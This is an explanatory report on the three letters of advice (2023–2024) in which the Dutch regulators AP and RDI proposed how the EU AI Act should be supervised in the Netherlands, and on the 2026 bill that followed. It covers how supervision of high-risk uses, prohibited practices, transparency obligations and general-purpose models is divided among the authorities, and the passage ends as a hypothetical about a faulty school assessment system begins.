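# The Dutch regulators' advice on supervising the EU AI Act, 2023–2026

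## The task set by the AI Act and the first advice of November 2023

Between November 2023 and November 2024, two Dutch regulators sent their government three joint letters of advice on who in the Netherlands should enforce the EU's AI Act. They were the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for telecoms, radio equipment and digital infrastructure. In April 2026 the cabinet proposed a bill that adopts most of the advice and divides the work among ten authorities, as it explained to the lower house of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026).

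### What the AI Act asks of a member state

The AI Act is a European regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Its rules are stricter for uses of AI that pose a greater danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 5 bans some uses, known as prohibited practices, including AI that manipulates people and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk systems remain legal, but those who develop or use them must meet requirements such as those on data and risk management.

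AI can count as high-risk under either of two annexes, and the Dutch advice distinguishes between them throughout. Annex I lists EU product laws covering machines, toys, medical devices and other goods. AI falls under it when it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a check by an outside organisation. Annex III lists eight fields of use, such as education, employment and policing. The danger in these fields usually comes from a system's decisions about people, such as who gets into a school, who gets a job or whom the police look at.

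Two further sets of rules apply across these categories. The transparency obligations in Article 50 require that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, a deepfake or other AI-generated content, or a system that reads their emotions. The other set covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can be used for many tasks. The European Commission supervises these models.

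Everything else falls to national market surveillance authorities. The term comes from EU product law, where such an authority makes sure that only goods that comply with the law reach the market. According to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, these authorities take enforcement action against AI systems under the AI Act. They can also have a system withdrawn from sale. This job is unfamiliar to many inspectorates. A schools inspectorate, for example, visits schools, but as a market surveillance authority it would also have to deal with the companies that make the software schools buy.

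According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check certain products before sale. One market surveillance authority must act as the single point of contact. The authorities must be able to work independently, and the state must give them enough money and enough staff who understand AI. The Act otherwise leaves member states a good deal of freedom, and they may appoint "any kind of public entity", in the words of the Commission's *Recital 153* page.

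The final Act limits this freedom in some areas. For Annex I products and financial institutions, the authorities that already supervise them are the default choice, and a state needs reasons to deviate. For policing, migration, the courts and elections, the Act sets extra requirements for the supervisor's independence. But for most of Annex III, and for the bans and the transparency obligations, each government had to decide for itself which authorities were suitable.

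It also had to do so by a fixed date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 113, in the original wording on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page, phased in the rest:

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Designation of national authorities; rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duties for Annex III systems |
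| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The EU has since moved some of these dates, including the one for Annex III, which is now December 2027 according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Even on the original timetable, the bans applied six months before any member state had to have an authority to enforce them. A year is also a short time to designate authorities by law, and a week before the August 2025 deadline most member states were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The Dutch government had already asked for advice while the Act was still being negotiated.

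### Why the government turned to the AP and the RDI

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate and the state secretary for digitalisation requested the advice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the RDI wrote in their first reply, *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), that the government had approached the RDI as chair of the Working Group on AI Supervision and the AP as coordinating supervisor of algorithms.

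The working group had existed informally since 2020. Regulators met there with the government's internal auditors and the Court of Audit to exchange knowledge and cases. By May 2023 it had more than twenty member organisations and met under the Inspectieraad, the joint council of the national inspectorates. The RDI also chaired a European working group of AI regulators, and in October 2023 it launched a training partnership with UNESCO and the Commission on that group's behalf. The employers' representative Vijselaar (2023) spoke for business at the launch, in *Het belang van toezicht op AI voor de industrie*. The RDI later told members of parliament in its *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* that no regulator can supervise AI systems alone.

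The AP's role had a more political origin. The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised an "algorithm supervisor" to guard against opaque, discriminatory and arbitrary algorithms. It set aside 1 million euros for this work at the AP for 2023, rising to 3.6 million a year from 2026. State Secretary A.C. van Huffelen explained the background a year later in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). She pointed to the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud, and to recruitment algorithms that had shut people out.

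The AP received a much more modest role than the name suggests. The consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners had found in 2019 that regulators' existing powers over government algorithms had no legal gaps, and had advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. In expert sessions in November 2022, many participants said that no single regulator could cover algorithms and AI, and few wanted a new complaints desk, since citizens already faced too many. So Van Huffelen gave the AP the task of spotting risks that cross sectors, improving cooperation between regulators and promoting a shared explanation of the rules. Regulators kept all their existing powers. In January 2023 the AP set up a new department for the work, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (algorithm coordination directorate).

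Parliament wanted to know whether the directorate could overrule other regulators. Van Huffelen answered in May 2023 that it could not, in the Tweede Kamer's second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023) on the subject. If a hospital algorithm processes personal data, for instance, both the health care inspectorate and the AP may be entitled to act, and they have to settle between themselves who does what. Some members found this inadequate. Leijten (2023) objected in *Motie van het lid Leijten* that the AP was an "expertise centre", not an algorithm supervisor. That seems a fair description of the directorate, although the AP could and did act against algorithms under data protection law, with fines if necessary.

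Neither adviser had authority over the other regulators whose future tasks it was to propose, so they had to write advice that some twenty organisations could accept. They held workshops with the regulators involved and then put the text to two joint bodies. The Inspectieraad approved it on 17 October 2023, and the Algorithm and AI Chamber of the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders did so on 26 October. The consumer, financial markets, data protection and media regulators coordinate their digital work through this platform, which had opened the chamber to non-members.

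### The first letter

The regulators sent the letter on 7 November 2023 and called it an interim advice. Their starting point was that the AI Act largely supplements existing rules. A regulator has to judge an AI system in the setting where it is used, and in most settings another law already applies and another regulator is already active. Building on existing roles would therefore keep the new system of supervision simpler. But because the Act covers so many different AI systems, the regulators considered it necessary to coordinate and to interpret the Act uniformly.

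The answer was easy for AI in products, because five bodies already acted as market surveillance authorities under the product laws in what is now Annex I (Annex II in the 2023 draft). They would supervise the AI in those products too. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024) lists them: the RDI itself and the inspectorates for food and consumer products (NVWA), transport and environment (ILT), work (the Labour Inspectorate) and health care (IGJ). These bodies knew the products and the manufacturers, and a maker of lifts or medical devices would not have to deal with an unfamiliar regulator.

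Annex III was much harder. The eight fields in the draft were biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and training; employment; access to public services and essential private services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and borders; and the courts and elections. The AP and the RDI expected these to contain about 25 to 30 specific applications. Apart from critical infrastructure, most were outside the remit of the five product authorities. Many touched on the work of a sector regulator, an existing inspectorate for one field, but those regulators were not market surveillance authorities. The letter left two options for supervising these applications, and the choice could differ by field.

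The government could make the "nearest" sector regulator the market surveillance authority for its field, or it could appoint one broad authority for Annex III, which would hold the formal powers and draw on the sector regulators' knowledge when using them. The AP and the RDI did not yet set out the advantages and drawbacks of each option, but announced that the regulators would map them for each field. Much of the argument can be reconstructed from the rest of the letter and the surrounding political debate.

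The main argument for the nearest regulator is that it knows the context. An education inspectorate knows how a test result affects a pupil's prospects, and schools know the inspectorate. The cabinet leaned towards the same view in its answers of 20 October 2023, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). It wanted several regulators involved because assessing the risks of AI used for hospital triage, or to support a judge, requires knowledge of the field. It added that specialist knowledge of algorithms was also necessary.

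The AP and the RDI warned of a drawback: the sector regulator's role, scope and way of working might have to change, which needed closer analysis. For example, an inspectorate that has always dealt with schools would have to examine the developer of exam-marking software, which may have its offices in another country, and judge whether the developer managed its data properly. If this happened in every field, the country would have to build up the same scarce expertise many times over.

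A broad authority avoids this duplication. It can gather technical knowledge in one place, makes a uniform reading of the Act easier, and does not change the sector regulators' missions. But it would know little about schools, asylum procedures or job centres, and it would depend on sector regulators being willing and able to help an authority with powers they lack. In October, members of the liberal party D66 had asked the cabinet whether several supervisors might end up passing responsibility to one another. That worry applies to both options, and arguably more to the broad authority, because almost every case would then involve two regulators.

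However these points balance, some applications would need a broad authority because no particular sector regulator covers them. The letter's example was access to and use of public services, which cuts across many parts of government and which the regulators could not trace back to particular sector regulators. Since the Netherlands would have to create or equip a broad authority in any case, the open question was how much of Annex III to give it. This weakens the case for also equipping several sector regulators. The letter did not name a candidate, and the regulators made their choice in the second letter, six months later.

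### Coordination, and what remained open

The letter was more definite about coordination. It proposed that the RDI coordinate supervision of AI in products and the AP coordinate supervision of the Annex III fields. Each would also build general expertise that other regulators could call on, the RDI in product supervision and the technology, and the AP in fundamental rights and other public values. Both would be the link to cooperation at European level. The two regulators were recommending themselves, but the division matched what each already did, and the joint bodies had agreed to it. The coordinators would also have no authority to give other regulators orders. In any actual case, the competent market surveillance authority would take the lead and keep final responsibility.

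Dividing supervision along the two annexes has a weakness, which the letter partly acknowledged. The bans, the transparency obligations and the rules for generative AI and general-purpose models belong to no sector and to neither annex. The letter suggested only that these might be supervised in the same way, with designated authorities and coordination by the AP and the RDI, and left the details for later. A single incident can also fall under several laws. If an AI system discriminates, several regulators may have grounds to act, depending on what caused the harm and whom it affected. The draft Act also let fundamental-rights authorities, which enforce EU rights law, prompt a market surveillance authority to investigate. The letter mentioned the AP and the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, as examples, but did not yet settle how they would fit in or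 who would serve as notifying authority.

Each regulator also still had to decide whether the new role suited it. An existing product authority might face unfamiliar kinds of companies and applications, while a sector regulator might find that market surveillance fit poorly with its mission. All of them wanted sufficient extra money, a demand they repeated in the final advice. They also asked the government to involve every relevant ministry, since many sector regulators answer to ministries that had taken no part in the request.

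Most importantly, the Act had no final text yet. Until the negotiators had settled the contents of Annex III, nobody could say exactly which applications needed a supervisor, and the AP and the RDI thought it premature to assign the roles. They hoped to send detailed advice in the first quarter of 2024. Ministers discussed the interim letter with the regulators on 1 December 2023, and negotiators in Brussels reached agreement on the Act later that month. Many rounds of voting and linguistic correction followed (Wolswinkel, 2024), and the Act did not appear in the Official Journal until 12 July 2024. By then the regulators had sent their second letter, dated 16 May.

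## The second advice of May 2024: who supervises high-risk uses and banned AI

In their second letter, the AP and the RDI proposed the AP as the broad authority that the first letter had left unnamed. The AP would be the market surveillance authority for most of Annex III and all prohibited practices. The exceptions were critical infrastructure, which would go to the RDI and the transport inspectorate (ILT), and financial services, which would go to the financial markets authority (AFM) and the central bank (DNB). Sector regulators such as the education inspectorate would keep their existing powers and work alongside these authorities.

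The advice again had wide backing. Twenty other regulators helped to prepare it, according to the RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly*. The Algorithm and AI Chamber agreed to it on 25 April 2024 and the Inspectieraad on 1 May. The AP and the RDI discussed it with ministers on 16 May, the date of the letter.

### Why the regulators preferred a few broad authorities

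According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI, the regulators worked through Annex III one field at a time. They listed the sector regulators active in each field and compared their goals, roles, mandates and powers. In a series of workshops, they wrote a sheet for each field setting out the considerations for each possible market surveillance authority. They also worked out what the job would demand and where the AI Act restricts the choice. They concluded that in most fields the sector regulator was not the obvious candidate. The letter contains this overall conclusion but not the sheets, so readers cannot tell how close the choice was in any one field.

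The Labour Inspectorate, for example, knows employers and can see how software that ranks job applicants affects people. But the employer is only the last link in the supply chain. One company develops the software, another may import it and a third may sell it. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, may serve several sectors without belonging to any of them. A market surveillance authority has to supervise the whole chain and, above all, judge whether the provider has done enough to limit the risks.

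This is product supervision with unusual powers. The authority works under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance and must be ready to have a faulty system taken off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give it full access to their documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, as far as its task requires. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and if tests and audits based on the other material have not been enough. An inspectorate would need staff who can understand the documentation, data and code.

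The authority must also consider a wider range of harms than most sector regulators, which often protect particular fundamental rights in their own field. The AI Act covers equal treatment, privacy, legal protection and other rights, as well as health and safety. In the recruitment example, the authority would have to check whether the software disadvantages women or older applicants, what personal data it uses and whether a rejected applicant can challenge the result.

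Each sector regulator would therefore need a much wider mandate, powers over unfamiliar companies and its own AI specialists. The AP and the RDI thought this would be expensive and fit poorly with these regulators' missions. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, added in the RDI summary that pooling expertise is efficient and that companies often develop AI for more than one sector. A single authority could notice, for example, that a company sells much the same ranking software to employers and universities.

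The argument is less convincing for regulators that already supervise products. The Labour Inspectorate is a market surveillance authority for lifts and professional machinery, and the health care inspectorate (IGJ) is one for medical devices. Both know how to deal with manufacturers, so unfamiliarity with product supervision is a poor reason to pass them over. The remaining reasons are the breadth of the rights involved and the cost of hiring AI specialists at several regulators.

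The cost argument seems the better of the two, because it would apply even if every inspectorate could learn the work. But it holds only if most of the necessary expertise applies across sectors. Where an authority needs to know how schools or workplaces function, it has to get that knowledge from sector regulators, who need staff to provide it. The AP and the RDI accepted this and asked for extra money for those regulators too.

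### The allocation of Annex III

The regulators proposed the following division:

| Annex III field | Sector regulators involved | Proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | RDI | AP |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | RDI and ILT | RDI or ILT, depending on the domain |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Education inspectorate | AP |
| 4. Employment | Labour Inspectorate | AP |
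| 5(a). Public benefits and services | Inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs; Labour Inspectorate | AP |
| 5(b). Creditworthiness and credit scores | AFM and DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services; AP for the rest |
| 5(c). Pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services; AP for the rest |
| 5(d). Emergency calls and dispatch | IGJ; justice and security inspectorate | AP |
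| 6. Law enforcement | Justice and security inspectorate | AP |
| 7. Migration, asylum and borders | Justice and security inspectorate | AP |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | None | AP |

The regulators chose the AP for biometrics, education, employment and public benefits because it worked on algorithm risks and already supervised many developers and users of AI under data protection law. As a market surveillance authority, it could also tackle a fault in an AI system itself, such as a test used by hundreds of schools, instead of dealing with one or a few users.

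The AP is less suited to supervising software that prioritises emergency calls, because giving a call too low a priority may delay the ambulance and harm someone's health rather than their privacy. The AP and the RDI acknowledged this health risk and wanted the AP to exchange expertise closely with the health care and justice inspectorates.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* classes AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk when it is a safety component in the running of digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The danger is mostly physical. The RDI and the ILT already supervised parts of the field and had experience of market surveillance. The ILT would usually take road traffic and water, and the RDI the rest. In borderline cases they would agree on the most practical approach. They still had to look at possible links with the regulators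 for mining and nuclear safety.

**Financial services.** The Act makes the existing financial supervisor the default supervisor for AI that a financial institution markets or uses in direct connection with its financial services. The AP and the RDI saw good reason to follow this default. Financial law already imposes some of the AI Act's requirements, and on some points an institution that complies with the financial rules counts as complying with the Act. Two supervisors could easily interpret the overlapping rules differently.

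Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use of AI, but the supervisor depends on who does it and why. If a bank uses AI to estimate whether a customer will repay a mortgage, the AFM and DNB would supervise it, because the bank is a financial institution and the score helps it decide on a loan. If an energy supplier uses a similar score to decide whether a new customer must pay a deposit, the AP would supervise it, because the supplier does not provide a financial service. The AP would also be responsible if the bank used AI to select its own staff, since recruitment is not a financial service.

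Who should act is less clear when a specialised company sells one scoring system to both the bank and the energy supplier. If the score disadvantages certain groups because of how the company trained the system, the fault affects both customers. The AP and the financial supervisors would then have to agree on who approaches the developer. The AP and RDI left the precise boundary for the AFM and DNB to work out, and in a note to their table they describe the AP's role outside finance as only one possibility.

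**Policing, migration, justice and elections.** The AI Act leaves much less choice of supervisor here. For these uses, including biometric systems, Article 74 requires the supervisor to be either the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The AP already qualified, and any alternative would first have had to meet those conditions. The regulators wanted the justice and security inspectorate, which knew the use of AI in policing well, to work closely with the AP.

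Supervising AI in the courts posed a further problem. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, but Article 74 forbids supervision that affects judges' independence or interferes with their judicial work. If the AP found such a system unreliable and ordered its withdrawal while judges were using it in pending cases, it would arguably influence how the judges reached their decisions. The regulators still proposed the AP as supervisor, but noted that the consequences of the Article 74 requirement needed further study. The cabinet later chose a different solution for the courts.

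### One authority for the bans

The AP and the RDI considered it particularly urgent to appoint an authority for the prohibited practices, because the bans would be among the first rules to apply. They proposed that the AP supervise all eight of the Act's bans.

Five of the bans concern biometrics or policing: biometric identification by the police, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition, the scraping of facial images, and predictive policing. They are closely connected to high-risk uses in Annex III. For example, police software that assesses the risk that someone will offend is banned if it relies solely on profiling and otherwise falls under Annex III. An authority has to examine how the software works to know which rules apply, and two authorities could reach different answers, so there is good reason for one body to enforce both sets of rules.

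The police need permission from a court or an independent administrative body before they use biometric identification. The regulators had not yet worked out how that permission would relate to market surveillance. For instance, a judge might allow the police to use a system that the AP considers unlawful.

The other three bans cover manipulation, exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and social scoring. They overlap with the work of the consumer and competition authority (ACM), which enforces consumer law and the EU's Digital Services Act. If an online shop uses AI to find when a customer is least able to resist an offer, the ACM may be able to act under consumer law and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) under the ban. The AP and RDI wanted the ACM and AP to coordinate their strategies. They also considered making the AFM responsible for manipulation and exploitation in financial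 services, but first wanted the AFM and the finance ministry to study the overlap with financial law.

The regulators gave two reasons for choosing the AP over the ACM: these bans also relate to data protection, privacy and the prevention of surveillance, and the AP would already supervise most of the other bans. The first reason is only partly convincing, because AI can manipulate people without using personal data, as the cabinet acknowledged in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The choice therefore rests mainly on efficiency, and the ACM would have been a defensible alternative for manipulation.

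Experience in other countries is inconclusive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes enforcement of the bans as highly scattered, with several authorities responsible in some countries, and found that nobody had announced any enforcement action a year after the bans took effect. But penalties had been possible for only about six months by then, and many member states had appointed authorities late.

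The EU has since added two bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), gives their start date as 2 December 2026. With one authority for the whole of Article 5, both bans go to the AP. Dividing the bans among authorities by subject would have required a new decision about each.

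### Fundamental-rights authorities and the sandbox

The government also had to identify the fundamental-rights authorities within three months of the Act's entry into force. The AI Act helps these bodies obtain information for their existing work. The AP and the RDI proposed at least two: the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), for fundamental rights in general and equal treatment in particular, and the AP, for data protection. The list could have been longer, since Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, the Austrian government's explanation, also mentions consumer and child protection, media supervision and elections as relevant areas.

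Suppose a woman complains to the Institute that recruitment software rejected her because of her sex. The employer may not know how the software reached its result. As a fundamental-rights authority, the Institute could obtain documentation from the software's developer and take part in the market surveillance authority's investigation. The regulators asked for funding for this work, especially where systems meet the Act's product requirements and the technical standards but still endanger people's rights.

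The proposal gave the AP two roles in the same cases. As market surveillance authority, it would have to inform and assist the fundamental-rights authorities, and it would also be one of those authorities. The regulators noted that the AP would have to account for this in how it organised itself internally. On data protection, one part of the AP would in effect check another, so much of the outside scrutiny would have to come from the Institute.

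The last proposal concerned the regulatory sandbox, in which authorities help developers to meet the AI Act. The Act allows several authorities to run a sandbox together, and the AP and the RDI offered to coordinate. Their role would include keeping interpretations of the Act consistent and reporting to the European Commission's AI Office. The authority likely to supervise a system later would lead its sandbox project. A developer of recruitment software would work with the AP, and a developer of AI for medical devices with the health care inspectorate. The coordinators would also invite all other regulators to join each project.

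Under this arrangement, the developer learns how the rules apply from the body that will enforce them, and that body can take decisions during the project. However, an authority may later find it awkward to act against a system it helped design. The regulators did not discuss this risk, but it seems acceptable, since advice from a body that cannot enforce the rules would be much less useful to a developer.

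### The case for and against the AP

The arguments for a broad authority are not by themselves reasons to choose the AP. The RDI had more experience of supervising products and would build up technical knowledge of AI. The government could also have created a new body. Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025) notes that some member states set up new central authorities, while others used existing ones such as their data protection authorities.

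The AP's main advantage was its experience with the effects of AI on people. Its *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024) gave examples from several sectors: adaptive tests for pupils in the last year of primary school, cameras that monitor behaviour at companies, and housing associations that use AI and scraping to detect fraud. The AP had also fined Clearview AI, partly for collecting biometric data without consent, which supports the claim that it could act against the developers of AI systems as well as their users.

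When the final advice appeared in November 2024, the AP also cited the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities work together, to support an important role for itself in product supervision where AI makes decisions or judgements about people. Security Management's *Toezicht op gebruik van AI vraagt om geïntegreerde aanpak* (2024) printed the AP's statement. The Board's support carries some weight, but its members have an obvious interest in the question.

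The most important objection comes from the second letter itself, in which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and RDI admitted that supervision under the AI Act, which is modelled on product safety law, works differently from supervision under data protection law. In a data protection case, the AP checks whether an organisation has a legal basis for using personal data, uses no more than it needs and keeps the data accurate. Under the AI Act, it would have to judge whether a product's design, documentation and risk management meet the requirements, and sometimes order its withdrawal from the market. The AP had never been a market surveillance authority, and the Clearview fine is only partial evidence of its suitability because the fine was for unlawful use of data.

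The AP proposed to keep the new task separate and recognisable alongside its data protection work, as it had done with its algorithm directorate. This is sensible, but the more strictly the AP separates the two, the less the new supervisors benefit from the data protection experience that was a reason to choose the AP. The AP hoped to preserve some of that benefit by sharing tasks such as complaint handling.

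There was also reason to doubt whether the AP could take on so much. Tilburg University and Berenschot's *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025) concluded that the AP already had a large remit but had chosen to broaden its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world. The evaluation called this a "great promise". In October 2024 the AP complained that its funding lagged far behind the country's digitalisation and that AI was making the problem worse. For 2024 the RDI and the algorithm directorate had together received 3.1 million euros to prepare for the AI Act, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024).

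The agreement of so many regulators also doesn't prove much. The AP helped write advice that greatly expanded its own role, and the proposal spared most of the others a large and expensive new task, so they had good reason to accept it even if they had doubts about the AP.

The choice still seems right, mainly because of the rules for policing, migration and elections. The AP was the only candidate that the Act explicitly named for these fields, so a different authority for education and employment would have left the country with two bodies building the same expertise in AI and fundamental rights. The RDI could help the AP with product supervision, while it would probably be harder to give the RDI the AP's experience with rights. But this holds only if the AP has enough staff. The regulators made their whole proposal conditional on sufficient money and staff for the new tasks, and ministers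 who adopted the advice would also have to agree with them on the funding.

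## The final advice of November 2024: products, transparency and cooperation

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the RDI sent their third and last letter on 7 November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force. It covered what the second letter had left aside: AI in products, the approval of conformity assessment bodies, the transparency obligations and general-purpose models. It also explained in detail how the many regulators could work together under the Act. The Inspectieraad had approved the text on 8 October and the Algorithm and AI Chamber on 17 October.

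The regulators wanted to handle the Act's complexity among themselves rather than pass it on to the organisations they supervise. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Final opinion on supervision of AI* (2024), the press release that accompanied the letter, they promised that businesses could keep dealing with the regulators they already knew. This was accurate for makers of toys and lifts but less so for schools and employers, because the AP would enforce the AI Act in their fields while the education and labour inspectorates kept working under other laws.

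### AI in products

For Annex I, the regulators kept to the principle of the first letter that the authority for a product also supervises the AI in it. Section A of the annex contained twelve product laws, which they divided as follows:

| Authority | Products |
|---|---|
| NVWA | Toys; gas appliances; machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| Labour Inspectorate | Lifts; pressure equipment; equipment for explosive atmospheres; machines and protective equipment for professional use |
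| ILT | Recreational craft and jet skis; cableways |
| RDI | Radio equipment |
| IGJ | Medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis |

Section B covers road vehicles, railways, aviation and other transport. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products. The EU first has to write the requirements into the transport laws. The regulators proposed that the ILT supervise almost all of Section B if that happens. They still had to find out whether any authority already supervised products under the law on civil aviation security.

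The regulators warned that their table would not settle every case, especially for machines and protective equipment. They gave the example of a professional machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The Labour Inspectorate supervises professional machines and the NVWA supervises food safety, but it was not yet clear which would be responsible under the machinery rules. The NVWA might sensibly deal with the food and the Labour Inspectorate with the machine's manufacturer, but they would still have to share their findings, since one fault caused both problems.

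In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU did this because the two laws might overlap. IBF Solutions explains that, because of this move, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Similar borderline cases can still arise with protective equipment, for example if a company sells the same AI-equipped helmet to building firms and cyclists.

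As coordinator of the five product authorities, the RDI would help them learn from each other's approaches, report to the European Commission and raise problems that nobody else was dealing with. Each authority would need to know enough about AI to judge its effects in the products it supervised, but could leave harder technical questions to the RDI.

The regulators also wanted the RDI to have its own powers over AI systems that do not fit within one authority's domain. A company might, for example, sell the same AI component to makers of toys, lifts and medical devices. The RDI would take up such a case in consultation with the other authorities, and might enforce the rules alone or with them. This would ensure that some authority was responsible for each case. The RDI would still depend on the other authorities' knowledge, because a component that is safe in a toy may be dangerous in a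 lift. The regulators had yet to work out who would do what.

### The approval of conformity assessment bodies

Under the existing product laws, either a ministry or a market surveillance authority already acted as notifying authority for conformity assessment bodies. The regulators advised the government to leave these responsibilities unchanged. An organisation that already checked lifts and also wanted to check the AI in them would apply to the authority that had approved it for lifts, rather than to a new one.

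The RDI would handle applications that did not fit this arrangement, which could include those from organisations that wanted approval only for the AI Act, for several product laws at once, or for systems outside Annex I. The last group is small, because biometrics is the only field in Annex III that needs a notifying authority. In the other fields, providers may assess their own systems, as the cabinet explained to the Tweede Kamer in 2026.

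The RDI would also advise the existing notifying authorities on AI, except for medical devices, where the IGJ would advise them. Some central advice seems necessary, because otherwise one authority might approve an organisation that knew little about AI while another rejected a similar one. The authorities could also ask the Raad voor Accreditatie, the Dutch accreditation council, to carry out assessments.

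### Transparency obligations

The transparency obligations also cover many systems that are not high-risk, such as a municipality's chatbot, a program that summarises texts or a tool for making deepfakes. The regulators considered two ways to supervise these obligations. The government could divide supervision along the lines of Annexes I and III, with each market surveillance authority handling transparency in its own field, or give as much of it as possible to one authority.

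The regulators preferred one authority for the transparency obligations, mainly because these obligations do not match the fields in the annexes. An image generator may belong to none of the fields, while people may use one chatbot in several of them. If the government divided the work by field, it would still need another authority for the systems that fit none, and a chatbot's developer might have to deal with several regulators. The obligations also have a different purpose from the high-risk rules, which require developers to control dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights. The transparency obligations protect trust in information by requiring that people be told what they are dealing with.

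These are good reasons for a single authority, but they do not explain why it should be the AP. The regulators cited the AP's proposed role in Annex III and its work as coordinator of algorithm supervision, and said that the duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is close to data protection law. However, if supervising transparency is so different from supervising high-risk systems, the AP's role in Annex III is a weak reason to give it this task too.

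The ACM and the Commissariaat voor de Media, which supervises broadcasters and video platforms, have closer links with deception and disinformation than the AP. All three might be involved if a deepfake spreads on a video platform. The AP would check whether the maker had labelled it, the ACM whether the platform met its duties under the Digital Services Act, and the Commissariaat whether the platform protected children. The regulators recognised this overlap and wanted the AP to work closely with both. The AP still seems a reasonable choice, because neither of the others has an obvious connection with emotion recognition or government chatbots.

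The regulators proposed one exception, under which the AFM and DNB would supervise financial institutions. They said this followed from the AI Act itself. If a bank offers its customers a chatbot, for example, these supervisors would check whether customers know they are not talking to a person. The exception covered chatbots, AI-generated content and deepfakes, but the AP would still supervise the duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

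The regulators also answered a question from the second letter by proposing that the AFM supervise financial institutions' compliance with the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The AFM would act, for example, if a lender used AI to exploit a customer's confusion and sell an unsuitable loan.

### National work on general-purpose models

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but companies build many AI systems on them, and national authorities often supervise those systems. Suppose a company builds recruitment software on another company's language model, and the software ranks women too low. The fault may lie in the model or in what the software's developer did with it. The AP could investigate the software, request information about the model and ask the AI Office to investigate whether the model's developer complied with the Act.

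The regulators said the AI Office could not manage alone because there were already too many general-purpose models to check and because the Act limits what the Office can do about some open-source models, which anyone may use and adapt for free. National authorities can still act against the systems that companies build on these models. The Act's exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or the transparency obligations, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the current text of the Act.

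National regulators might also be the first to notice harm. A schools inspectorate, for example, may hear before anyone in Brussels that a popular chatbot is giving pupils false information. The regulators wanted the AP and the RDI to collect such knowledge, build expertise in the models and their wider risks, and share it with the other authorities. The two had not yet decided whether to do this jointly or divide the subjects between them.

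They also asked the ministries to examine a practical problem with complaints. A company that builds on a general-purpose model may complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. If the complaint reaches the Dutch contact point, someone has to forward it to the AI Office, and forwarding it might require a basis in national law.

The Digital Omnibus has since reduced the national role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, for example, runs on its provider's own models. The Office has the same responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. AKOS notes that national authorities still supervise some systems that combine a provider's own model and application, including those in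 Annex I products, policing, the courts and financial institutions. The AP would also supervise many applications that run on another company's model, but it would have a smaller role in supervising the best-known chatbots than the regulators had expected.

### A faulty system in nearly every school

The regulators used a hypothetical example to show why the authorities had to coordinate their decisions. In it, almost all Dutch secondary schools use the same high-risk AI system to assess pupils' performance, but the system turns out not to meet the AI Act's requirements and may discriminate. The example is realistic, given that some adaptive tests in Dutch primary schools were already AI systems.

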